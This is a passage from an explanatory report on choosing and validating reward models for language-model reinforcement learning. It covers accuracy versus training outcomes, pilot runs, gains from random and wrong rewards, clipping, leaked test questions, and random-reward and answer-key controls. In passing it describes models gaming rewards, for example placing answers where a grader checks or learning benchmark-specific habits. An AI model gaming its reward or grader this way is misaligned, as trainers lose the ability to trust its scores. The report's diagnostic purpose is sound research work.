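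A trainer who picked the most accurate of the 13 reward models would choose OffsetBias and have a regret of 26%. A trainer who picked by harm-aware accuracy would choose GRM, which gave the largest rise, and have a regret of zero. But GRM scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than OffsetBias on that measure, a difference of two of the 500 test prompts, so a different sample of prompts could easily have reversed the choice. Picking the model with the highest published RewardBench 2 score would have led to a regret of 36%.

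For this language model, the published figures for all 13 reward models give a rank correlation with the rise in true reward of about 0.14 for accuracy and about 0.29 for harm-aware accuracy. With 13 reward models, the 95% interval around 0.29 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so a single language model can't establish that harm-aware accuracy is better. The evidence for harm-aware accuracy is that it usually did better than ordinary accuracy across the language models, and also with another dataset, another reward model as the truth, and a GPT model judging the results. But its correlations in the main experiment stayed below 0.4, and in some settings they were negative. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

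These measures can fail to predict the result of training, as they did for InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. Training with it raised the true reward of the three-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.220 but lowered that of the one-billion-parameter version by 1.945, and the three runs agreed closely. Its accuracy on the test pairs was 82.8% in both cases. A Skywork model with an accuracy of 82.6% raised the smaller Llama model's true reward by 0.390.

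### Why the studies disagree

The highest correlations come from best-of-$n$ sampling, which uses the reward only to choose among finished answers. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and RLOO use the reward thousands of times, and each update changes the answers the reward scores next. Two studies tested the same rewards in both settings and found that accuracy predicted the results of best-of-$n$ sampling better than those of policy gradient training. The gap was small in the synthetic study, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.64, but large for the decent rewards in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Reward variance, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure, also matters only for policy gradient training.

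DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, lies between the two. It changes the model's parameters, but the reward models scored only answers from the starting model, not those the policy wrote later. This offline training gives the policy less opportunity to find a reward's errors than online training does. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require a reward to have different properties.

The correlations with and without the three bad rewards show that the range of rewards matters at least as much. The synthetic study also covered a wide range of label noise, whereas Frick and colleagues chose only strong reward models. A correlation of 0.87 in one study and a negative correlation in another can therefore both be correct.

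The evidence is mixed on whose answers the test should use. In the synthetic study, using pairs of answers written by the policy raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-$n$ from 0.75 to 0.64. The choice of prompts had a clearer effect. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts, its correlation with the result of training was negative for all four language models. Their results also don't support a strict rule that the reward model and the policy should come from the same family, since RM-Gemma-2B, from a different family, gave the second-largest rise for Llama-3.2-3B.

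The studies also measure success in different ways, using human votes, test scores or the scores of another reward model. Noise in human votes lowers any correlation with them, and a reward model used to score the results may favour rewards similar to its own. Shang and colleagues found weak correlations even though the same model labelled the test pairs and measured the results, so mislabelled pairs can't explain their finding. More accurate labels alone would therefore not make ranking accuracy a reliable predictor.

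### When to run a short pilot

A very low test score is a good reason to reject a reward. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the two rewards with scores below the chance level of 25% gave no real improvement or did serious harm. A high score means the reward is worth trying, particularly if the test used the training prompts. A difference of a few points between two decent rewards is a poor predictor of which one will train the better model. The trainer can rely on the score much more if the reward will only select among finished answers.

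For policy gradient training, a short pilot run is the better test once only a few candidates remain. It is especially useful for reward models that come from a different model line or were trained on different prompts, since these did badly in PPO despite excellent scores. The pilot should use the actual policy, prompts and training method, and its results should be graded against a reference standard. Substituting a smaller model is risky. A pilot on the larger Llama model would not have revealed that InternLM2-1.8B-Reward would ruin the smaller one, and a pilot on a smaller model could likewise miss a failure in a larger one.

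Each candidate reward should have two or three pilot runs with different random seeds. In Shang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, repeated runs with the same reward typically differed by about 0.01, while the best two rewards were 0.045 apart. Three runs each are enough to detect a gap that large. A pilot would not separate OffsetBias from the smallest Skywork model, but their results are so close (0.278 and 0.277) that it doesn't matter which one the trainer picks.

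Tests made before training are still useful for choosing which rewards to pilot. For Llama-3.2-3B, a shortlist of the two most accurate rewards would have included the best one. It would have left out RM-Gemma-2B, which came second despite having the lowest accuracy of all 13. A trainer who can pilot more than two rewards should therefore include one or two that did well on another measure, such as reward variance.

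A pilot can reveal slow learning or an early collapse, but it can't rule out gaming that starts later. A pilot of 100 steps would have missed the late decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge. High-variance rewards can also lead early but fall behind later. The trainer has to keep checking the full run against the reference standard, even after a good pilot.

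## If the model improves, was the reward the cause?

A pilot run can show that a model scores higher after training, but not that the information in the reward caused the improvement. Training can also raise scores in ways unrelated to what the reward measures. For example, the model may start putting its answer where the grader checks for it, or make more use of a method it already had. To isolate the reward's contribution, a trainer has to compare the result with that of training on a reward that carries no information.

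### Gains from random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) made this comparison for mathematics by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO for 300 steps with each of several rewards. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The untrained model solved 49.4% of them.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The correct answer | 29.1 |
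| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding them by the answer key. Random rewards given 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Never giving a reward changed nothing, because every advantage was zero.

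Other model families responded very differently. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random, format and wrong-answer rewards, and OLMo models improved substantially only with the correct-answer reward. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that need few or no correct labels, which improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the others. This matters for the evidence on verifier errors, because nearly all of those training studies used a Qwen model.

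### Habits the model already had

One explanation is that training strengthened a useful habit. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 59.5%, about half of the observed gain. Other changes, such as less repetition, may account for some of the rest.

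Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the habit directly. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, more than training on the format reward did. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model doesn't use code well. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was given only for answers without Python. The wrong-answer reward still helped under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation.

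By contrast, when the rewards came from the answer key, the share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that correct rewards taught the model something beyond the habit of writing code.

### Does clipping favour likely outputs?

The habit explains which answers became more common, but not why random rewards would make them more common. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far the policy can move on one batch of answers. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Clipping cancels further upward pushes on a token's probability once it rises above 1.2 times its value at the start of the batch, and further downward pushes once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

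Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes cancel out on average. But a token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit set by clipping, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore removes some of its downward pushes and none of its upward ones. Less likely tokens can hit both limits. Overall, clipping favours tokens that were already likely.

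When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same model and similar settings, but their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. Clipping could still matter, because a small push in a constant direction adds up over many updates, while random pushes tend to cancel. The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation, but unstable training makes it hard to draw conclusions from a few runs.

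Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They took a Llama model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and trained it on random rewards without clipping. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but the model collapsed at around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain.

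Their mathematical argument compares a random reward with a perfect one. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, a perfect reward gives the correct answers a total push of $n(G-n)/G$, before any division by the standard deviation. Using a random reward instead loses the same amount on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. The loss is smaller for the stronger model, but it is still the whole push, so on average a random reward does not push either model towards correct answers. The argument can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why those models improve.

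### Leaked test questions

Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate was zero.

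To test whether leaked questions explain the gains, Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. But being new is not the only way these long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems. Writing Python may help less with them, for example, so this experiment doesn't show whether the original gains came from remembered answers or useful habits.

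Shao and colleagues' results on two years of the AIME competition allow a closer comparison. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while rewards based on the answer key raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data was collected, the answer key had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough, but they fit the view that much of the gain depended on familiar questions.

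*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch a Qwen model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could have learned a better method for solving some of those questions, so this choice partly assumes that the gains come from memorisation.

Memory and habit probably both contribute. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which it couldn't do by recalling answers alone. But it stops writing code when the same problems have a different story, so the habit of writing code seems to depend on familiar wording. Leaked questions also can't easily explain the Llama model's improvement if its family had not memorised the test, but Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's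 base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### Does this contradict the theory?

A coin-toss reward has a $J$ of zero, so a model should learn nothing about correctness from it. The gains don't contradict this prediction, because they can come from parts of training that the simplified theory leaves out, such as clipping. The theory also describes average movement, and Gupta and Joshi describe the expected result when $J$ is zero as drift, which can move a single run in either direction.

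The wrong-answer reward is harder to explain, since it never rewards a correct answer and so has a negative $J$ on its training problems. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to correct, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. Some may even have been correct, as Gupta and Joshi cite another study that built labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% of which were right. The test problems also differ from the training problems, so a habit that training strengthens can help on the test even if the model learns wrong answers to the training problems.

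### A floor and a ceiling

To measure how much of a gain comes from the reward, a trainer can add two training runs that differ from the original only in the reward. One uses random rewards and provides a floor. The other uses the answer key, or another reference standard, and provides a ceiling. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a diagnostic control in future work.

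If $S$ is the score after training, the reward's contribution is

$$\frac{S_{\text{proxy}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{answer key}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a model starts at 50 and reaches 66 with the proxy, 56 with random rewards and 71 with the answer key. The proxy's contribution is the gain over random rewards divided by the answer key's gain over them, which is 10/15, or 67%. Measuring both gains from the starting score would give 16/21, or 76%, because it would include the six points that random rewards also produced.

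For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the contribution is 74% for the majority vote, 35% for the wrong-answer reward and −99% for the format reward. The 35% depends on a difference of 2.7 points, or about 14 test problems, so it could easily be luck. When the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors in the scores cause large changes in the ratio, so the trainer should report all the scores with it, including the starting score. If random rewards damage the model, the floor falls below the starting score, and a proxy can show a positive contribution merely by doing less damage than random rewards.

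The type of random reward matters too. A coin toss gives nearly every group mixed scores, whereas the proxy may give every answer in a group the same score, in which case the coin toss would change the policy far more often. A closer control is to calculate the proxy's scores as usual and shuffle them among the answers in each group. This preserves the number of ties and the spread of the scores but removes their connection to the answers.

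A comparison with a random reward also can't show whether the model learned correctness from the proxy or only format. To separate the two, the trainer can add a run that rewards format alone and use its score as the floor. If the format run in the invented example reached 61, the proxy would contribute 5 of the remaining 10 points, or 50%.

### A judge compared with both controls

Agnihotri and Kapoor used both a floor and a ceiling in their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B and a calibrated judge that never saw the answer key. They tested each model on MATH-500, with four answers per problem, after 100 steps of training on mathematics problems. The values in the last column come from applying the formula above to their results.

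| Reward | Score | Gain in points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | 0.65 | 0% |
| Uncorrected floor for comparison | 72.2% | 0 | |
| Ordinary judge built on the same language model | 75.5% | 3.35 | 66% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 4.65 | 98% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 | 100% |

Without a random-reward run, a trainer would have to use the untrained model's score as an uncorrected floor. Doing so here would raise the ordinary judge's estimated contribution only from 66% to 71%, because random rewards had so little effect. But random rewards had added 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a floor measured on one model can't be used for another.

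The calibrated judge beat random rewards by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.05 to 6.05. It scored 0.1 points below the answer key, with an interval for the difference from −1.75 to 1.50. If we treat the 4.1-point gap between random rewards and the answer key as exact, the judge could have achieved from 57% to 137% of that gain. The two judges differed by 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the experiment doesn't establish that calibration produced a better policy.

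Other results suggest that the calibrated judge and the answer key taught similar things. Both raised the average answer length from 837 to about 1,050 tokens, while random rewards barely changed it. With the calibrated judge, the model solved 31 problems that it had failed in all four attempts before training, and lost 15 that it had previously solved. With the answer key, it gained 32 and lost 12. With random rewards, the gains and losses were nearly equal, at 25 and 22.

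In a separate run on hard problems, the judge raised the MATH-500 score by 1.9 points, and the answer key raised it by 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor report no random-reward run on those problems, so the reward's contribution there is unknown.

### Several seeds and model families

These intervals reflect the choice of test problems and the sampling of answers, but not the variation between training runs, because Agnihotri and Kapoor trained once per reward. That variation can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same supervised training on Greek reasoning examples three times, changing only the random seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had attributed to their data or training recipe.

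If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$, detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ between two rewards at the 5% level, with a 90% chance of success, takes roughly

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per reward. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per reward. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, two runs would be enough to detect a difference of 4 points, but a difference of 1.3 points would need 13.

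Some effects are large enough to confirm with fewer runs. In the reinforcement learning stage of the Greek study, for example, the real reward reduced the share of answers missing the requested last line more than ten times as much as random rewards did. The share of responses in which the answer leaked into the reasoning also fell from 3.5% to zero, with no comparable change under random rewards. The study had no answer-key ceiling for these behaviours, but the comparison with random rewards alone is good evidence that the reward caused the changes.

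A trainer who wants to improve one model mainly needs to run the controls on that model. Anyone who claims that a reward works in general should repeat the whole comparison on at least one other model family, because a behavior that improves Qwen's performance can reduce Llama's.

### Does the gain transfer?

If a gain disappears when the format changes, the model probably learned the format from the reward. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a fixed set of markers around the user's question, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to Shao and colleagues' paper, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu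 argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

A trainer can check whether a gain came from adapting to the training template by testing the model before and after training, both with and without the template. Suppose the untrained model scores 50 with the template and 62 without it, and the trained model scores 66 and 64. The gain is 16 points with the template but only 2 without it, so most of the improvement came from adapting to the template.

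Rephrasing a policy's answers can also help show what it learned from a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used GRPO to train a policy on scores from a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing the trained policy's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that part evidently depended on how the policy expressed its reasoning. The remaining 57% doesn't prove that the reasoning improved, because the reward model could make other mistakes that rephrasing doesn't remove.

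The last test is to give the model new tasks that require the target capability. If that capability is fixing real bugs in unfamiliar code, the tasks could be bugs that users reported after the model's training data was collected, in projects that the reinforcement learning didn't use. The trainer should run the random-reward and answer-key models on these tasks too and recalculate the proxy's contribution. If the proxy contributes 67% on the old benchmark but close to zero on the new bugs, while the answer key still produces a clear gain, the proxy has taught the model something specific to the benchmark.
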